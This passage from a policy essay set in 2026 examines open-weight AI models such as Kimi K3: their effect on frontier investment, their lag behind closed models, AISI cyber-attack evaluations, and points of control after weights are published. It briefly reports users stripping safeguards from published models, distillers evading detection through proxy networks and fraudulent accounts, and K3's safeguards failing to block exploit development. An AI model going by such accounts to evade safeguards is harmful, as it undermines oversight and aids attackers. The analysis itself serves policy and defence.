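| 4-month lead, then a year of reduced sales | 4 | 6.7 | 10 | Just |
| 4-month lead, monthly revenue of 5.4 | 10.8 | 0 | 10 | Just |
| 4-month lead, training 2.5 times cheaper | 4 | 0 | 4 | Breaks even |

Open developers publish methods that make training cheaper. Closed developers can use these methods too, although they have probably found some of them already. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. Interconnects traces one of the design changes behind the claimed gain to work that academics helped develop from 2024.

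Ball's claim therefore has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that investment at the frontier stalls or falls as open models get closer, which spending figures could disprove. The weak version is that investment grows, but less than it would have without open rivals.

### Why close rivals can raise investment

This calculation leaves out what a company would earn if it didn't invest. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop. A developer with no close rival could earn $18 billion from it, or $10 billion by continuing to sell its old model. The new model adds only $8 billion, less than its cost, so the developer stays with the old one. If close rivals appear, the new model would earn $12 billion, but the old one would earn only $1 billion because customers would leave. Investing now adds $11 billion, so the developer invests, even though competition has cut the new model's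 earnings by a third.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) calls this the escape-competition effect and contrasts it with the Schumpeterian effect, in which competition discourages innovation by reducing the reward for it. Ball's argument relies on the Schumpeterian effect.

In their model, an industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. How much research each firm does depends on three things: a leader's profit π, the strength of competition Δ, and the rate h at which a firm that has fallen behind catches up by copying. Δ runs from 0.5, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they compete away all their profits. The rates of research are:

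- for each of two level firms, n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h
- for a firm that is behind, √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

Suppose π = 0.5 and h = 0.2, which are again invented values. Moving from full collusion to full competition raises the research rate of a firm level with its rival from 0.53 to 0.82, but lowers that of a firm that is behind from 0.42 to 0.29. Firms also spend less time level when competition is fierce, and level firms are the ones whose research competition increases. Total innovation can therefore rise with competition at first and then fall, a relationship called the inverted U.

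Faster copying is this model's closest equivalent to a shorter open-weight lag. Under full competition, raising the copying rate h from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the research rate of a firm level with its rival from 0.82 to 0.62, as Ball would expect. But a firm that is behind also catches up sooner, so the two spend 35% of their time level instead of 23%, and the frontier advances about 14% more often. Under full collusion, the same change slows the frontier slightly. These results depend on the assumption that a leader does no research while it is ahead, but OpenAI and Anthropic plainly do research while ahead. The model shows that faster copying can speed up or slow down the frontier, but it can't establish which happens in AI.

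Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 listed British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, and treated smaller profit margins as a sign of more competition. To separate cause from effect, they used events that changed competition for reasons other than innovation, such as privatisations and the European single market. Patenting followed an inverted U, rising with competition until margins fell to about 5% and then declining. Research spending is closer to Ball's claim, but far fewer firms had data on it. Using it instead of patents produced a curve of the same shape that was not statistically significant.

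It is hard to say where frontier AI would sit on this curve, because the answer depends on how profit is measured. A developer that keeps half its revenue after running costs seems to face little competition, so more competition should make it innovate more. But Aghion and colleagues measured competition by operating profit. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the leading laboratories as loss-making, which would put them beyond the competitive end of that scale.

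Later findings also conflict. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) review research that found an inverted U in several countries, a negative relationship in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. One possible reason for the American result is that British rivals were closer to one another technologically than American rivals were, which gave them a stronger incentive to escape competition by innovating. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 study, and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that competition helps innovation more often than it harms it.

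If so, the theory supports rivalry among closed developers more than it supports open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest competitors. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that between them they have recently released a model every 51 days on average. An open developer several months behind adds less pressure to stay ahead, but it still limits what the leaders can charge for anything its models can match.

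### Less room for caution

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if AI developers shared their code and ideas freely. He thought a general rule of openness might reduce research spending by removing monopoly profits. But it would also reduce duplicated work, and companies would still have reasons to do research. For example, copying takes time, and some companies could profit from related products, as they did with Linux. He could not say whether progress would speed up or slow down overall. Bostrom wrote before published weights became the main form of openness, but much of his reasoning still applies.

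Bostrom was more confident that openness would make the race closer. When everybody has the same methods, more developers are near the frontier, and the leader can't pause without losing its lead. He imagined a safety measure that takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works. If enough competitors are close behind, at least one of them will probably go ahead without it. For the same reason, it becomes hard for developers to adopt a safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

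The pauses of summer 2026 lasted weeks, less than the several months by which open-weight models lag the frontier. A six-month pause might outlast that lag. At present, though, a developer that paused for that long would fall behind a closed rival sooner than an open one, since OpenAI and Anthropic would normally release three or four models between them in six months. Open models would matter more if the closed developers agreed to pause together. Their agreement could last only until the open developers caught up, unless it covered them too.

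Testing before release can also shorten a developer's lead over open models. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate an equivalent delay of 114 days between Anthropic's Mythos and the public release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If the delay doesn't change when open developers catch up, nearly four months of testing cuts a 12-month lead to about eight months. The true loss is probably smaller, because open developers learn partly from the answers of models already on sale, so a delay slows them too.

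### How long the lead lasts

Epoch AI has the most systematic estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier in general capability, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model has to score higher outright, not just come within the margin of error. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on this measure the lag has grown slightly.

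Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that open models are catching up faster. They measured how long it took an open model to match the first closed model of each new kind. It took 8.5 months for models that reason step by step. For models that act as agents, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They say the time halves with each generation, but they have data on only three generations, and one of the agent results is well short of a halving. Their finding is compatible with Epoch's, because open developers can copy each breakthrough faster while closed developers make breakthroughs more often.

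*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored higher, at 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

These figures probably understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because closed developers don't always release their best models. In September, its test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly put the lag at about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

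Doubling Epoch's four-month estimate gives a lead of eight months, which in the invented example returns $8 billion, still less than the cost. If revenue ended when the benchmark lead did, none of these estimates would justify the investment. But customers don't choose models on benchmark scores alone. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Fable 5 on their own selection of tests and still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

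### Prices and customers

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro achieves benchmark results comparable to GPT-5.5's at about a twelfth of the price. Epoch noted in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A customer satisfied with o1's abilities could have cut its bill drastically within months of o1's release.

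The discount seems to shrink near the frontier. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, more than three times the usual price of GLM-5.2, and thezvi calls it only modestly cheaper than the leading closed models. It also tends to use more tokens per task, and on one word-puzzle benchmark it cost more to run than Fable. Lower prices for open models don't show that closed developers have cut their own prices. Showing that would require records of what closed developers charged for a fixed level of capability before and after an open model reached it.

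The most commonly cited evidence that customers are switching comes from the routing service OpenRouter. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens and found that Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Chinese laboratories had 52% of the tokens among the nine largest suppliers, up from 15% a year earlier.

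ARY's headline presents OpenRouter usage as worldwide usage. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that the service handles only 1–2% of all tokens. Customers who have settled on a closed model usually buy directly from its developer, so OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare or switch models. Its figures also exclude consumer products such as Google's AI search summaries.

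Share of tokens also differs from share of spending, because premium suppliers' tokens cost 10 to 30 times more, according to CodeSOTA. If all the non-Chinese tokens in its count cost ten times as much as the Chinese ones, the Chinese models' 52% share of tokens would be about 10% of spending. At thirty times, it would be under 4%. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% from March to July 2026 as customers moved to cheaper models.

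But OpenRouter also misses a lot of open-model use, such as when an insurer runs a model on its own machines or a company buys directly from a host. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared. So the shift is probably real, even if OpenRouter exaggerates it. Its speed also depends on computing capacity, as Moonshot showed when it had to stop accepting new K3 subscribers soon after the launch.

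### Revenue and share prices

The leading companies have grown despite this competition. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at over $65 billion a year, almost all of it added since May 2025. That is about $5.4 billion a month, as in the fourth row of the table. With the invented margin of 0.5, a four-month lead would pay for a $10 billion model. This calculation favors Anthropic, because part of its revenue comes from older models and its next model may cost much more than $10 billion. But it shows how a fast-growing market can make up for a short lead.

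Investors have sometimes expected competition from open models to do more harm. According to Cloutier and colleagues, shares of companies building AI infrastructure fell sharply after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, then quickly recovered. Thezvi thinks the market misread the news because many people compared the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on computing for one training run with American labs' entire budgets, and overlooked that anyone who wanted to run R1 would need chips.

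On the day in July 2026 that Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Google's shares fell 4.4%, SpaceX's 3.1% and Nvidia's over 2%, according to thezvi. This is weak evidence that investors expect open models to reduce the leaders' profits. Thezvi's figures don't subtract the movement of the whole market, and they can't include OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares. Technology shares also fell again the next day. Nvidia's fall fits Ball's theory only if investors expected the company to lose more orders for training chips than it gained for chips to run K3.

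### What rising investment refutes

Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports $410 billion for 2025, so the planned increase is 77%. Open models were only a few months behind the frontier throughout this period, so the strong version of Ball's claim, that open models make investment stall or fall, has been wrong so far.

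Scores on Epoch's capability index show a similar pattern at the frontier. OpenAI's models gained about 0.8 points a month from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024, about 0.9 from o1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and nearly 1.0 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that progress accelerated, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

Neither trend refutes the weak version. The published total of $725 billion doesn't show what the cloud companies would have planned to spend without open models. If they would have planned $800 billion, open models reduced investment by $75 billion, even though it rose by 77%. If they would have planned only $650 billion, open models increased it by $75 billion.

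The total also covers servers that Amazon and Microsoft rent out for running existing models, including open ones. If Aaron Levie is right that people use more AI when it gets cheaper, open models could raise this total while reducing the money available for the next closed model. Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic on training would test Ball's claim better than spending by Amazon and Microsoft.

The $725 billion is also a limited test because companies planned it before Kimi K3, the first open model in some time that many customers could seriously compare with the best closed ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser's projection of over $1 trillion for 2027 predates K3's release by two weeks. Budgets well below that projection would give Ball's weaker claim some support, although a shortage of chips or electricity could also lower them.

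## What can be controlled after model weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses most of its control over that model. Anyone can copy the file, share it and run it on a machine the developer knows nothing about, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

The developer of a closed model can update it for every customer. When Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 after the June export order, customers could not keep the old version. Moonshot can publish a safer Kimi K3, but a criminal who prefers the first one will keep it. The developer of a closed model can also monitor how customers use it and refuse to serve those who abuse it. Moonshot doesn't know who is running K3 on their own machines and could not stop them if it did. Users can also remove the safeguards built into a published model, and Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning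 users sometimes weaken them by accident.

After publication, the developer can still forbid certain uses through its licence, but the licence is hard to enforce against somebody the developer cannot find or sue. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models. Chinese military users allegedly ignored those terms.

Many customers do not want a developer to be able to change or withdraw a model they rely on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists protection against this as a benefit of open weights.

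Clark observes that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies through which somebody can intervene, and that this assumption fails for a model like K3. Governments and companies can still act on the decision to publish, chips, large-scale hosting, business use, and the defences of attackers' targets. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

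### The decision to publish

Before the weights are published, the developer and the governments with power over it can still make a single decision that applies to every later user. Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. That left eleven days for outsiders to test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. Özcan and colleagues would make such intervals part of a tiered system, in which a developer opens a model further only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. Similarly, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

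The United States has mostly left this decision to developers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export bureau issued a rule that controlled the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes the bureau's reasoning that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". Four months later the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for the exemption, which is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. That is a good argument against trying to control the weights afterwards, but it gives little reason to forgo a check before publication.

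Users can avoid any national rule on publication by waiting for a developer in another country to publish a comparable model. The American review of new models, which exempts US open-weight models, shows how little reach such a rule might have. According to thezvi, Moonshot did not submit K3 for review, which led Dean Ball to comment, "I guess the program really is voluntary". Ball also wondered whether California or the EU would try to make Moonshot follow their frontier AI laws, and thezvi presumes that neither will for now.

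Since most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, China's government has the most power over whether weights are released. According to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, regulators led by the commerce ministry were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about tighter export controls, which might limit the transfer of weights abroad. At about the same time, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in a speech. A formal proposal for export controls had appeared by October. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow, though it is not doing so now.

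A Chinese government order restricting the release of open models would probably slow the spread of capable ones more than anything the US government could do alone. But Chinese officials would presumably write it to protect Chinese interests, which may not coincide with other countries' concerns about risk. For instance, they could block the release of a model because it was commercially valuable and allow the release of a more dangerous one. The order would also leave K3 and its predecessors in circulation.

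### Chips and hosting

Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and chipmakers can check their customers. These controls mostly affect future models, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips running for months. American policy has been inconsistent. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes licences that reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China while members of Congress were looking for ways to restrict remote access to chips through foreign cloud services. IST thinks the sales help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power in the short term. Companies that cannot buy chips legally can smuggle them, rent them in another country or use Chinese ones.

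Running a published model takes far less hardware than training it. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes half a byte, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten H200s. It would fit on two standard eight-chip servers, which officials looking for clusters of thousands of chips will not notice. Renting is also cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Chip controls can still limit scale. An attacker who wanted ten thousand such attempts with GLM-5.2 would need about $460,000 and a supplier willing to provide that much computing.

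Chinese developers also train their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published on 20 November, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. Thezvi agrees that distillation is clearly part of how Moonshot made K3, but says it is "nothing close to the whole story". Closed developers can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk and cut them off. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the congressional findings, some Chinese developers got round this with proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Better detection might widen the gap between open and closed models, but it can't affect models already published.

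Most people who use a model as large as K3 rent it from a host, so hosts can recover some of the control the developer gave up. They can check who their customers are, look for signs of abuse and refuse service. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering making US hosts liable for Chinese models by order. It was also considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a list of companies that cannot be sent American technology without a licence. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips and software, but would not by itself forbid Americans to download K3.

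A user can avoid rules on hosts by running the model on private machines or renting from a host in a country without such rules. Many criminals lack the money or skill to do this, but government hackers have both. If liability were strict enough, hosts would drop Chinese models altogether, and some legitimate customers would then run the models themselves, where no host could see how they were used. Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly argues that export controls on the models would end open access by requiring developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, and would do little about domestic misuse.

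### Businesses that use Chinese models

Governments can also tell businesses and agencies which models they may use. The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the systems of federal civilian agencies in October. The November congressional report recommends going much further. Its sponsors, the Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months investigating how three companies used Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built its own coding model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi.

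According to Yeni Şafak, the main recommendations are that the government ban Chinese models from its own systems and from federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The government would also support American open-weight models and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. None of these recommendations was law at the end of November.

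The Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* in November 2026. The aim was to discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule. Airbnb responded that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran its few Chinese ones only through approved US providers.

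Disclosure works only if a company knows what it is using. A customer of Anysphere's coding tool might not know that it contains a Chinese model, which is the best argument for the bill of materials. Companies that don't disclose are also hard to catch. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's figure that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones, but that count misses companies that run models on their own machines. Even the government has trouble keeping track. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

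These proposals mainly address dependence on China and the security of the companies that use its models. They do very little about misuse. Even if every American airline and bank disclosed that it used Qwen, a fraudster could still use a copy of it. There is also little evidence of harm to the companies, since the investigation did not establish that using Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of them. Uren calls its warning that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how the models behave "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have hidden flaws. He strongly prefers the recommendation to build an American alternative.

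In their foreword, Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later paid billions of dollars to replace it. The comparison is fair about how dependence begins, but replacing a model usually means changing software, not hardware. Switching would be harder for Anysphere than for Airbnb, because Anysphere built its own product on top of a Chinese model. Another difference is that an equipment manufacturer can keep sending updates to equipment it sold years ago, while Moonshot cannot send anything to a downloaded copy of K3. Moonshot could have hidden something in the model before publication, which is a good reason to test it.

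### Defences at the target

Defences at the target work whichever model the attacker used, including a stolen or closed one. Software companies can fix flaws, and their customers can install the fixes. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. Attackers then look for organisations that haven't taken these precautions, such as a hospital with old software or a supplier that doesn't check orders. So how well these defences work depends on how many organisations adopt them and how soon.

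In cybersecurity, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time. If a closed model can find a new kind of flaw, trusted defenders can use that model to fix their systems before an open-weight model can do the same. AISI estimated this lag with two sets of tests.

The narrow tasks test individual skills, such as finding a software flaw or reverse-engineering a program. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from ones for technical people with little security experience to ones for experts with more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

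The other tests use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The main one has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the cyber ranges must have been longer than seven months.

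AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The ranges are the weaker evidence because there are few of them, they have no active defenders, and a model may stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking. However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. The American testing body, CAISI, found longer lags in general ability, about eight months for V4-Pro and six for GLM-5.2, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Neither figure is an estimate of the lag in biology.

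The interval's value depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a closed model gains a new ability on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and defenders start work at once.

| Time needed to patch | Work finished | If an open model catches up after 4 months (7 August) | If it catches up after 7 months (7 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 June | 2 months to spare | 5 months to spare |
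| 6 months | 7 October | 2 months exposed | 1 month to spare |
| 9 months | 7 January 2027 | 5 months exposed | 2 months exposed |

In both cases, a company that patches in two months is safe and one that needs nine months is exposed. With the 6-to-10-month lag that AISI found in 2025, a company that needs six months would always have finished in time.

The table overstates how much time most defenders have. Few could start on 7 April, because Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. A company that had to wait for the public release of Fable 5 on 9 June would have two months less in every case, so even a two-month repair would end on 9 August, just after the earlier date. Average repair times also don't show how long the slowest organisations take, and an attacker needs only one unpatched target. If 10,000 organisations use a program and 95% patch it within two months, 500 are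 still open to attack.

### How close Kimi K3 came to Mythos

AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview made in April. Kimi K3 arrived three months after that jump, and people immediately disagreed about how close it had come. Axios reported in a headline that China had just erased America's AI lead. According to thezvi, that claim was based on K3 ranking first for web page design, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

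Thezvi thought K3 was still "solidly behind Mythos Preview", which was already three months old, so he took three months as the minimum lag. Other estimates he collected were longer. An unofficial score on Epoch AI's capability index put K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that its basic training, before the later stages that refine a model, was about eight months behind. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overall.

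Early evidence on K3's cybersecurity ability conflicted. On one private benchmark, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which AISI had named with Mythos Preview as one of April's two big advances. But a security researcher found K3 weaker than Grok 4.5 on most of his own tests. One proposed explanation for the weaker results is that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Fable, which refuses many requests about hacking, so K3 had fewer good examples to learn from.

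A later government test suggested that K3 had not caught up. AISI and CAISI jointly ran it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack for each of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while K3 was well behind and failed at the hardest levels. K3 still beat GLM-5.2, making it the best open-weight model on such tests. Its safeguards did not block work on the attacks.

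The result may understate K3 somewhat, because a token limit like the one AISI set in its July tests would hold K3 back more than a concise model. Even so, a government test of turning flaws into attacks is much better evidence about Mythos's most worrying ability than a vote on web design. It also suggests that the four-month column in the table was too pessimistic for that ability, since K3 was the strongest open-weight model tested by early August and had not caught up. Thezvi still expected an open model to match Mythos within a few months of K3, so defenders had gained only weeks or months.

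### What openness gives in return

The joint test of K3 supports the case for openness. Once the weights are public, a government institute or a university can examine a model for as long as it likes, without the developer's permission or supervision. The developer of a closed model can decide who tests it, for how long and on what terms. Some safety research, including AISI's work on model transparency, also requires the weights.

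Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect it but does not ensure that anyone will. Thezvi found no standard testing of open models for biological risk, even though K3 scored above Opus and GPT-5.5 on a test of judgement in computational biology. He also relayed reports that K3 had no safeguards in that field. If outside evaluation is one of the main benefits of openness, somebody has to fund it, and it would be more useful before publication than after.

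Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in, when closed models refused to help. An organisation can also adapt an open model to look for the organisation's own weaknesses. A company can take sensible precautions with a model it doesn't fully trust. DoorDash, for example, told the congressional investigators that it treats everything the model produces or proposes as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files.

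The most important defence of openness is the marginal risk argument, which is that a model should be judged by how much danger it adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks, older models and closed models whose safeguards fail. Restricting a model that adds very little danger therefore achieves very little. Anthropic used much the same reasoning against the Fable 5 order when it reported that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed the government.

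Defenders of openness add that building a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group without AI has a 20% chance of making a sound plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly. If the three are independent, its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. If an open model raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, the group's overall chance is still only 0.8%.

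Materials and skill keep the risk low, but the model still quadruples it. If a hundred groups try, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The argument also assumes that the model helps only with planning. If it could also help with laboratory work and double the chance of success there, each group's overall chance of success would reach 1.6%. The argument is less reassuring for cybersecurity, because an attack is made of software and a capable model may supply much of the skill.

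Marginal risk also depends on the starting point. Suppose five releases raise the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 80%, each adding 12 percentage points. Each model adds only 0.12 percentage points to a group's chance of success, but together the five quadruple it, from 0.2% to 0.8%. A regulator that compares each model only with the previous one could approve them all. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date would avoid this, but a sixth developer whose model was no more helpful than the fifth could fairly complain that keeping it private would not make anybody safer. NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, observed in a Biden-era report that companies that published weights did not always publish their most advanced models. As long as they keep their best models private, the marginal risk of the ones they publish should be lower than tests of those models in isolation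 suggest.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Opponents of restrictions on open models can point to a failed attempt to stop the spread of software. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally export encryption software only in weakened form, often with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke such a key in eight days by trying combinations on about 120 workstations.

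Strong encryption spread despite the US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code, took the book abroad and scanned it. The Clinton administration abandoned most of the controls in January 2000. In 2015, many websites still accepted the weakened keys that the controls had required, and researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

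This history supports the view that a government cannot control a file after publication, and that trying to can leave honest users with worse security. It is weaker evidence about the other points of control. One programmer could write PGP at home, and it ran on an ordinary computer. Very few organisations can train a model like K3, and it needs expensive chips to run, so a government has a manageable number of developers and data centres to regulate.

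Delaying access is also more useful with AI models than it was with encryption. Encryption that was strong in 1991 could protect messages for many years, so keeping it from foreigners for six months achieved almost nothing. Six months is now enough to fix a lot of software before an open model can be used to attack it. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, although it frustrates the police, whereas a capable model can also be used to break into other people's systems. In the encryption dispute, Washington was trying to restrict exports of American software, while much of the present debate is about keeping Chinese models out.

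The legal comparison is also uncertain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* overstates the case law when it says that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected speech, so that a ban on publishing it would face the strictest form of review. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never did. Two years later another appeals court agreed that code was speech but applied a less demanding test. Nobody can read trillions of weights the way programmers read source code to learn from one another. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. In practice that would probably mean short deadlines for officials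 and a quick appeal to a judge.

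## What evidence would tell the accounts apart

Most events cited in this dispute fit every account of what restrains AI companies. For example, OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 could reflect its own safety framework, the difficulty of selling agents that break into other companies' computers, or the House's kill-switch bill. The release of Kimi K3 a month earlier may also have made an expensive training run look like a worse investment.

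An event helps tell the accounts apart only if it is more likely under one than another. Suppose someone initially thinks that self-restraint and fear of the law are equally likely explanations of how companies behave. If a pause in August had a 60% chance under self-restraint and a 50% chance under fear of the law, the pause should move the odds in favor of self-restraint only from 1:1 to 6:5. If it had a 10% chance under fear of the law, the odds would move to 6:1. The accounts may also all be partly right, in which case a test can at best measure how much one constraint adds to the others.

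The table lists five tests for which the accounts predict different results. Researchers should write down the predictions and measures before the data arrive, because people can explain almost any result afterwards.

| Test | Rival predictions | Measure | Comparison group | First data | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. White House accord | Voluntary standards: signatories improve more than others. Binding law: signatories keep the cheap commitments and neglect the costly ones. | Controls, audits and board reviews in place; releases delayed because of them | Frontier developers that did not sign | January 2027 | More careful companies may be more likely to sign |
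| 2. California's revenue threshold | Binding law: disclosure rises more above the threshold. Voluntary standards: it rises equally on both sides. Sceptics of state control: documents get longer but conduct stays the same. | Content of safety documents; incidents reported and days taken | Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Documents since January 2026; state incident report due January 2027 | Large companies already published much of this |
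| 3. Investment after open releases | Open diffusion: training budgets fall short of earlier forecasts. Other accounts: no shortfall linked to the release. | Closed developers' spending on training | Spending on servers that run existing models | Budgets for 2027 | Shortages of chips and electricity; safety pauses |
| 4. Attacks after an open model catches up | Dispersal: patching speeds up and harm stays level. Limits on release: harm rises before patching catches up. | Successful attacks that use the new ability; time taken to patch | Attacks with which the model gives little help | Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview | Attackers may use closed models |
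| 5. A costly measure that no law requires | Voluntary standards: some companies adopt it and keep it. Binding law: none do, or they drop it when a rival gains. | Revenue or time given up, and for how long | Similar measures that a law or bill demands | No fixed date | General law and fear of future law |

### Signing the accord

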